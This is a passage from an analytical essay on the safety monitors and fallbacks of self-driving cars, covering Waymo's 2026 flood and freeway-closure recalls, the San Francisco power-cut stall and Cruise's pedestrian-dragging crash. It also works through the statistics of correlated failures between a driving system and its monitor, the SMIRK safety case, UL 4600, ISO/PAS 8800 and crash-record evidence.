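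The car had detected the hazard, so better detection alone wouldn't have fixed this. Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to assess them. Extra time may not help much with floodwater, because its depth is hard to judge from the surface and may become clear only when the car drives in.

Waymo does not state in the filing how far the car was from the water when it detected it. At 64 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. The car made a bad decision if it detected the water at 100 m, but at 20 m it could not have stopped in time at that deceleration.

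That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places where fast roads were at higher risk of flooding. This restricts the operational design domain (ODD), as the method of Colwell, Phan and colleagues does, but the company set the restriction for the whole fleet instead of having each car work it out. It was quick and probably effective against forecast storms, but less so against a burst water main. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report.

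### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in the spring of 2026, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with NHTSA. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

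Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. With the update, cars were meant to recognise construction zones better, give the zones more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

The filing attributes the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves unclear which failure occurred, which is the most important fact for judging the monitors. If a car failed to recognise the zone, a monitor that relied on the same perception had no reason to raise an alarm. If the car recognised the zone but drove in to avoid something else, perception worked and the planner made the wrong choice. A plan checker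 with a rule against entering closed lanes might have caught the planning error but not the perception error.

Waymo left the field for the cause blank, as it did in the flood filing. It also didn't report whether any monitor raised an alarm in the 13 cases, whether the cars sent requests for help, or how long they stayed in the zones.

The summer update did not solve the problem. Rivers, citing the documents for another recall, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came after a further software update on 6 November, meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The dates are uncertain, though, because *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates a three-car incident on Route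 101 to 5 November. If this was the same event, it may have happened before the update, in which case it would not show that the update failed.

Rivers describes a separate incident on Highway 280, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Rolling roadblocks like this are rare but foreseeable, and a car that doesn't recognise one may treat it as slow traffic to overtake.

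California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to ban its vehicles from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that safety problems had now halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026. The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

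Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. The lack of collisions is good news, but 11 entries are too few to show that entering is safe. Even if each entry had a 20% chance of a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of 11 entries without one.

### The San Francisco power cut

The most visible mass fallback so far began with a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

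Waymo explained the delays in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that going ahead is safe. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

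Waymo adopted the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request may well have been reasonable, and many safety engineers would want a car to stop at a junction and ask for help. The danger came from many cars, possibly hundreds, doing this at the same time.

As the power cut went on, Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its work with the city.

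### Remote staff as a shared point of failure

Every car in the fleet relies on remote staff as part of its fallback, so a surge in requests can disable that part for all of them. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many requests arrived, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited. A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a system can fail.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 12 remote staff, each request takes 30 seconds to answer, and a moving car makes one request an hour. Each member of staff can answer 120 requests an hour, so 12 can answer 1,440, comfortably more than the 1,000 that arrive. In a power cut, each moving car makes four requests an hour. The queue grows, but a stopped car makes no new requests, so the queue settles when

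moving cars × requests per car per hour = staff × 120

With 12 staff and four requests an hour, that leaves only 360 cars moving.

| Situation | Cars stopped | Average stop per request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | about 8 | about 30 s |
| Power cut | 640 | 27 min |
| Power cut, with twice the staff | 280 | 6 min |
| Power cut, with half as many requests | 280 | 12 min |

A fourfold increase in requests makes the average stop more than 50 times longer. The calculation also leaves out how stopped cars affect one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. To clear a street, staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case.

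Waymo's update is closest to the last row, since better-informed cars should ask for help less often. But the car then makes more decisions alone, so its judgement at a dark junction has to be good. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it is, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them the cars made without help.

The same dependence can affect any part of the fallback that needs a person. If a design assumes that remote staff will respond to 99% of requests within a minute, that figure probably comes from ordinary days. The most important requests may come during a power cut, an earthquake or a mobile network failure, when many cars need help at once and some can't reach the staff. Multiplying a car's failure rate by the staff's usual failure rate would then badly underestimate the risk, for the same reason as with the steering relay.

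### What a remote operator can do in time

Remote staff are also too slow for most emergencies. In the Cruise crash, the taxi moved off 0.05 seconds after it first stopped. Quinn Emanuel cites interview notes in which one of Cruise's remote operators recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and being able to "see and hear the bumps". Another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to confirm these accounts.

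The whole second movement lasted seven seconds. Even if both operators were watching live, their reaction time of two to three seconds and some delay on the video link meant that an operator with a stop button could have shortened the dragging but not prevented it. The reports don't establish that the operators had such a button.

People are more useful once the car has stopped and can wait. If Cruise had required a remote operator to check the cameras before a car moved after any collision, the operator would have had time to notice the legs beside the rear wheel. Collisions are rare, so the rule would have added little to the staff's workload. A rule that requires the same staff to check thousands of dark traffic lights is much more likely to overwhelm them.

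The EU's rules likewise leave the car to handle the first few seconds of any emergency without remote operators, who are not allowed to drive it.

### Failures without a success rate

Recall filings and news reports mostly cover fallbacks that went wrong. A car that detects a dirty lidar, pulls into a parking space and waits for a technician produces no recall and probably no headline. The published counts therefore lack the figures needed to turn them into failure rates:

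| Event | Published count | Missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-overs after a collision (Cruise) | 1 that dragged a pedestrian | Collisions after which the car responded correctly |
| Dark traffic lights (Waymo) | More than 7,000 crossed | Requests for help, and cars that got stuck |
| Flooded fast roads (Waymo) | 1 entered | Floods at which cars stopped or turned back |
| Freeway closures, April and May 2026 (Waymo) | 13 entries listed | Closures that cars avoided |
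| Freeway closures, October and November 2026 (Waymo) | 11 incidents | Closures that cars avoided |

NHTSA's count of nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility had the same limitation. The counts of failures may also be incomplete. When Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, it considered "these and other events", some of which may not be among the 13 it listed.

Of the 24 freeway cases, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Luo and colleagues had conceded that misses might cluster like this in a large fleet. The cars run the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. If something detects the first car's mistake, an operator could immediately stop the rest of the fleet from entering that road, but on 18 May nothing had stopped the fleet by the time the seventh car drove in.

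Outsiders also depend on operators for the details of each failure. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October 2023, but nobody from Cruise pointed it out in the initial meetings with the DMV and NHTSA. Cruise's representatives planned to let a video show what had happened, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

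## What evidence supports a safety claim that rests on a monitor

Regulators mostly leave it to the manufacturer to show that a monitor makes the vehicle safe enough. The usual argument is a multiplication. If every missed failure caused an accident, then

accident rate = primary system's failure rate × monitor's miss rate

The primary system is the driving function that the monitor checks. A demand is any situation the primary system has to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the primary system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying these rates gives one accident in ten million demands.

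Testing the primary system's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate separately is much easier than testing the combined accident rate. Confirming a combined rate of one in ten million directly would take about 30 million demands without an accident. Confirming the two rates separately takes about 30,000 demands for the primary and 3,000 primary failures for the monitor. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution "illusory" because the miss rate depends on which failures the primary produces.

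### Why failures coincide

Suppose that 99% of demands come in clear conditions and 1% in fog, which makes both the primary and the monitor worse:

| | Primary fails | Monitor would miss the failure | Both, per million demands overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (99% of demands) | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Fog (1% of demands) | 1 in 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Average | 110 per million | 1.5% | |

Multiplying the averages gives 1.6 joint failures per million demands. The true figure is the sum of the last column, about 50 per million, or 30 times as many.

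Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, worked out the general rule for two programs that find the same demands difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended it to programs that find different demands difficult. Let p be the chance that the primary fails on a given kind of demand, and m the chance that the monitor would miss that failure. Then

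P(both fail) = average p × average m + covariance of p and m

The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to fail on the same demands as the primary. In the example it is about 48 per million, which is nearly all the risk.

The original multiplication is still correct if the miss rate is measured on the primary's actual failures. In this example, 91% of those failures happen in fog, and the monitor misses 46% of all the primary's failures. The error comes from applying a 1.5% miss rate, measured on a test set of mostly clear weather, to a car that fails mostly in fog.

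The covariance can also be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the pair is then more reliable than two independent systems would be. Suppose a radar-based monitor misses 2% of failures in clear conditions but only 0.1% in fog. Its average miss rate is 2.0%, worse than the first monitor's 1.5%, so a buyer who compared the averages would reject it, even though it reduces joint failures from 50 per million to 0.3.

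An engineer who knows that fog matters can do the calculation separately for fog, as in the table. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, build a more detailed model of this kind. It divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 m/s and whether a hazard requires it to brake. Recordings of human drivers supply the rates at which a car moves between these states, and tests of perception supply how long the car overlooks a hazard. On fast roads between intersections, the car overlooks a hazard for 0.8 seconds on average before it either notices the hazard late or crashes.

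Finer divisions leave less data in each. Popov and colleagues estimate one of their rates from two observations, and some transitions never occur in their recordings. Conditions also still vary within any division. If both systems fail mainly in the thickest patches of fog, even the figure of 50 per million is too low.

### Programs written independently

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1980s study by Knight and Leveson, tested whether two systems would fail independently if separate teams built them. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

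Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them actually had, the chance of eight failing on the same input even once in the million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000.

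The likely reason is that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students what had given them the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

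A second system can still be useful despite this result. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty, and in the fog example even the first monitor cuts accidents from 110 to 50 per million. The experiment shows only that independence should not be assumed without measurement. The issue is topical again because language models have made it inexpensive to produce many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Versions written by one model could well share more mistakes than those written by the experiment's 27 students.

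A primary and its monitor usually differ more than these programs did, since they do different jobs and may use different sensors. That should reduce the covariance, but a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk is hard to detect with any camera, regardless of who wrote the software.

### When a better driver has a worse monitor

The covariance can also change after the engineers measure it. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with a neural network that drives the car and a separate monitor that uses lidar without machine learning. They saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. Whenever a run ended in a crash, they replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The share of crashes prevented this way is the monitor's coverage, or one minus its miss rate.

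The monitor never changed, but its coverage did. In ordinary traffic it prevented 76% of the second version's crashes and only 57% of the fifth's. The fifth version was a safer driver, but the crashes it still had were harder for the monitor to prevent. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the loss of coverage outweighed the improvement in driving:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
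| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Extra training cut the network's own crashes by 26% but raised the whole car's by 18%. With the monitor, version 5 crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over all four traffic levels. An engineer who reused version 2's coverage figure would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The cars in this experiment crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions of the driving software came from a single training run, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a monitor's miss rate changes with the driving software in real products. Terrosi and colleagues present it only as proof that this can happen, which is enough to undermine a safety argument that reuses an old miss rate after the software has changed. They conclude that engineers have to test the monitor and the driving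 software together after every change to the learned component, which is much more work than testing them separately.

The replays also favored the monitor, because in a replay it could prevent crashes but not cause any. On a real road, a false alarm could cause another car to hit the vehicle from behind.

### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a multiplication that avoids the problem. They consider a complex primary beside a checker so simple that it may have no faults at all. In place of a miss rate, they use the probability that the checker is imperfect:

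P(both fail on a demand) ≤ primary's failure rate × P(checker is imperfect)

A perfect checker catches every failure of the primary, and the bound conservatively assumes that an imperfect one catches none. Whether the checker has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so fog can't raise the probability that it is imperfect along with the primary's failure rate. If the primary fails on 110 demands per million and engineers can justify 99% confidence that the checker is perfect, the bound is 1.1 failures per million demands, whatever mixture of weather produced the primary's failures.

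The engineers' doubts about the two numbers may still be linked. For example, if they have misunderstood how pedestrians behave, the primary may fail more often than they think and the checker may also be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat this dependence separately, and it weakens the final claim.

A perfect checker never misses a failure in any situation it meets in service. Mathematical proof can justify high confidence that a few lines of arithmetic, such as the RSS formula for a safe following distance, are correct. But a checker that applies the formula correctly to a wrong distance can still approve a dangerous plan, so the claim has to cover the checker's sensors too. The proof for the lidar slope test in *Perception Simplex* comes closer to this because it starts from raw lidar points, but it holds only for obstacles that are not approaching and only in clear air. Nobody could defend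 99% confidence that a neural network monitoring another neural network is perfect.

### Testing a miss rate

The miss rate of a learned monitor therefore has to come from tests. Engineers collect failures of the primary and count how many the monitor misses. By the same arithmetic as for conformal thresholds, 299 independent failures caught without a miss support the claim "at most 1%" with 95% confidence, because a monitor that missed more than 1% would manage this less than 5% of the time. Stricter claims need more:

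| Claimed miss rate | Failures to catch without a miss |
|---|---|
| at most 10% | 29 |
| at most 1% | 299 |
| at most 0.1% | 2,995 |
| at most 0.01% | 29,956 |

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, engineers must test it on 299 failures if it catches them all, or 473 if it misses one. If they then repair the monitor, they need to test it on new failures, because it will now catch the one they repaired it for.

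The last row matters because the earlier calculation from the EU's indicative figure gave a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. At one dangerous perception failure in 1,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 cars from the earlier examples would need more than eight years to collect 30,000 failures, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout. For comparison, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that British regulators accepted a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

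Wrong outputs from the same failure are not independent, and counting them separately is a common way to inflate the number of failures a monitor has caught. If a detector running at 20 Hz misses one pedestrian for ten seconds, it produces 200 wrong outputs, but a monitor that catches the failure has passed only one test.

### Where the test failures come from

Littlewood and colleagues stress that a test predicts reliability only if its demands occur in the same proportions as in real use. No source of failures for testing a monitor matches those proportions well.

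Fault injection is the cheapest source of evidence, and engineers know exactly what went wrong and when. It suits malfunctions such as a dead sensor, but is much less suitable for functional insufficiencies such as poor detection in fog. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian from the camera's object list, the pedestrian remains in the lidar's list, so a monitor that compares the two will catch the error every time. Real fog might have removed the pedestrian from both. Injection can therefore remove the sensors' tendency to fail together, which is the most important thing to measure in the test.

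A simulator can put fog in front of both sensors at once, but the result depends on how well it models the effect of fog on a laser pulse and a camera image, and on whether the engineers thought to include fog. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing every threat that the safety analysis identifies, since a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another. These tests would still omit any threat that the analysis missed.

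Road recordings contain real failures, including ones nobody anticipated. But unless reviewers also find the failures that raised no alarm, the measured miss rate will be much too low. Reviewing a random sample of driving, or comparing the vehicle's perception output with that of a slower, more accurate system after the drive, avoids some of this bias. The recordings also come from older software, which may have failed in different ways from the current version.

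A sensible programme would use fault injection to test hardware faults, simulation to find conditions where the monitor performs poorly, and road data to estimate how common those conditions are. It would report the monitor's miss rate for each condition instead of one pooled figure.

### SMIRK's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies rarely publish complete ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence, including a description of the system and a log of its known errors.

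SMIRK brakes in these steps:

1. Radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, and the car brakes.

The monitor is an autoencoder that can only prevent braking. It guards against "ghost braking", where the vehicle brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. If the neural network misses a pedestrian, the monitor does not run.

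The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements within a very narrow operational design domain: a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Below that claim are numerical requirements. A company that had not developed the network led the verification, on images that had played no part in training:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
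|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone fails the third requirement, so the safety claim rests on the monitor. The monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927 because it rejected real people as unfamiliar.

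In the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the verification used a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its monitor meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all the requirements.

Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved the only man in the verification images, a construction worker. The training images had shown two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably reacted to his work clothes. The novelty was again harmless to the network, which had recognised him almost every time, but here the false alarm stops the car from braking for somebody who works on roads.

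Two other design choices by Borg and colleagues affect the risk. The monitor ignores objects closer than 10 m, where it could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person. It also permanently rejects an object after rejecting it once. One wrong decision can therefore cancel the braking for a whole encounter, so the share of encounters affected may be higher than the 3.2% of images.

In the full simulation, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started within 20 m of the car. SMIRK never braked for the cubes, cones, spheres and pyramids in the 13 other scenarios, or in repeats of those scenarios with small random changes. Even if all 26 runs were independent, they would support only an upper bound of 11% on the ghost-braking rate for such shapes. They provide almost no evidence about how SMIRK would respond to a deer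 or a plastic bag. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator offers little variety in non-pedestrian objects.

Accepting more missed pedestrians in exchange for less ghost braking makes sense in a car with a driver. The hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and ghost braking as barely controllable. Without a driver, the first rating would no longer hold, and the same monitor with the same test results could make the car more dangerous. A driverless vehicle therefore could not reuse this part of the safety argument.

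SMIRK's safety case contains enough detail for an outsider to find these problems, which is the quality that matters most here.

### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many topics that the safety case must address but sets no pass mark for the vehicle. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold after release. If the safety case assumes that a monitor misses at most 1% of failures, an indicator should reveal when the monitor misses 5%.

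While driving, a car can't directly measure the probability that it will fail to detect a pedestrian on a crossing. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), who use this example in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, suggest substitute indicators such as the network's uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. Monitors often use the same uncertainty signals, so an indicator based on them may show no problem even when the monitor is missing failures. Checking a sample of recordings afterwards would give more independent evidence.

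ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the component, control over the data used to train and test it, an argument that the evidence is sufficient, and measures to keep the component safe in operation. In slides presented that February, before the document was published, Bondavalli (2024) raised the questions of which safety metrics to measure and what acceptance criteria to apply. Under the standard, developers must choose and justify the numbers themselves. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, takes a similar approach to the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system.

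The UN rules of June 2026 also centre on a safety case. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulations and have their safety management audited, and authorities may demand further tests. The draft requires that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance requirements.

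None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate or prevents a manufacturer from multiplying two averages if the assessor accepts it. But they do entitle an assessor to ask where the miss rate came from, whether the test failures match those on the road, and how the rate changes after an update. The value of a safety case depends heavily on whether someone asks these questions.

### Judging the vehicle by its road record

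A regulator could instead count crashes without assessing the individual parts. Waymo has the largest record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars drove those miles in real weather with every sensor, monitor and fallback working together, so the crash total already includes the effect of any covariance between the primary and its monitors.

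This is strong evidence about injury crashes. Human drivers would probably have had hundreds of them over that distance, so luck can't explain an 82% gap. The exact size of the gap depends on how well the comparison accounts for differences in roads, cities and the reporting of minor crashes.

Waymo's driving record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the US average, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. So even if there had been no deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, its record would only just support the claim that its death rate is no worse than average. Popov and colleagues add that regulators most need such evidence before mass deployment, when nobody can collect it.

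Supporters of road data reply that injury crashes are a reasonable guide to fatal ones, because many of the same errors cause both. This is plausible for ordinary city driving but less convincing for rare failures with severe consequences, such as entering a closed freeway lane where people are working. Waymo's cars did this 24 times in 2026 without hitting anyone, so an injury count would not have included these entries.

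The other main objection is that the software keeps changing. The 270 million miles cover many versions, and the current one may have driven only a small part of them. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would take 55 weeks to reach 275 million, and developers update their software far more often than that. Operators can answer that they test each update on recordings and in simulation, and that a long record of improvement makes a sudden decline unlikely. Littlewood and colleagues accept predictions from such trends, provided nothing important about the process changes and the latest fix did not make things worse. They also warn that a record from one environment does not predict reliability in another, so miles on city streets are limited evidence of reliability on freeways or in a snowy city.

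For the question of whether Waymo's cars now injure fewer people than human drivers on the streets they already serve, the road record is better evidence than any product of a failure rate and a miss rate. It can't show how much of the credit belongs to the monitors. These two invented cars have the same number of accidents:

| | Dangerous failures of the primary | Monitor's miss rate | Accidents |
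|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Car B | 1 in 100 hours | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 hours |

The difference matters when conditions change. If a new kind of weather raises both miss rates to 20%, car A's accidents double and car B's increase 200-fold.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that would separate the monitor's contribution from that of the rest of the system. The safety gain is the change in safety from adding the monitor, and it can be negative. The residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with an ideal system. The availability cost is the performance lost because of the monitor. Measuring the safety gain directly would mean driving on public roads with the monitor switched off, which no responsible operator would do. An operator can estimate it by replaying each alarm in simulation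 without the monitor's response, and by searching records of ordinary driving for failures that raised no alarm. Both methods need the operator's internal logs, which crash reports don't include.
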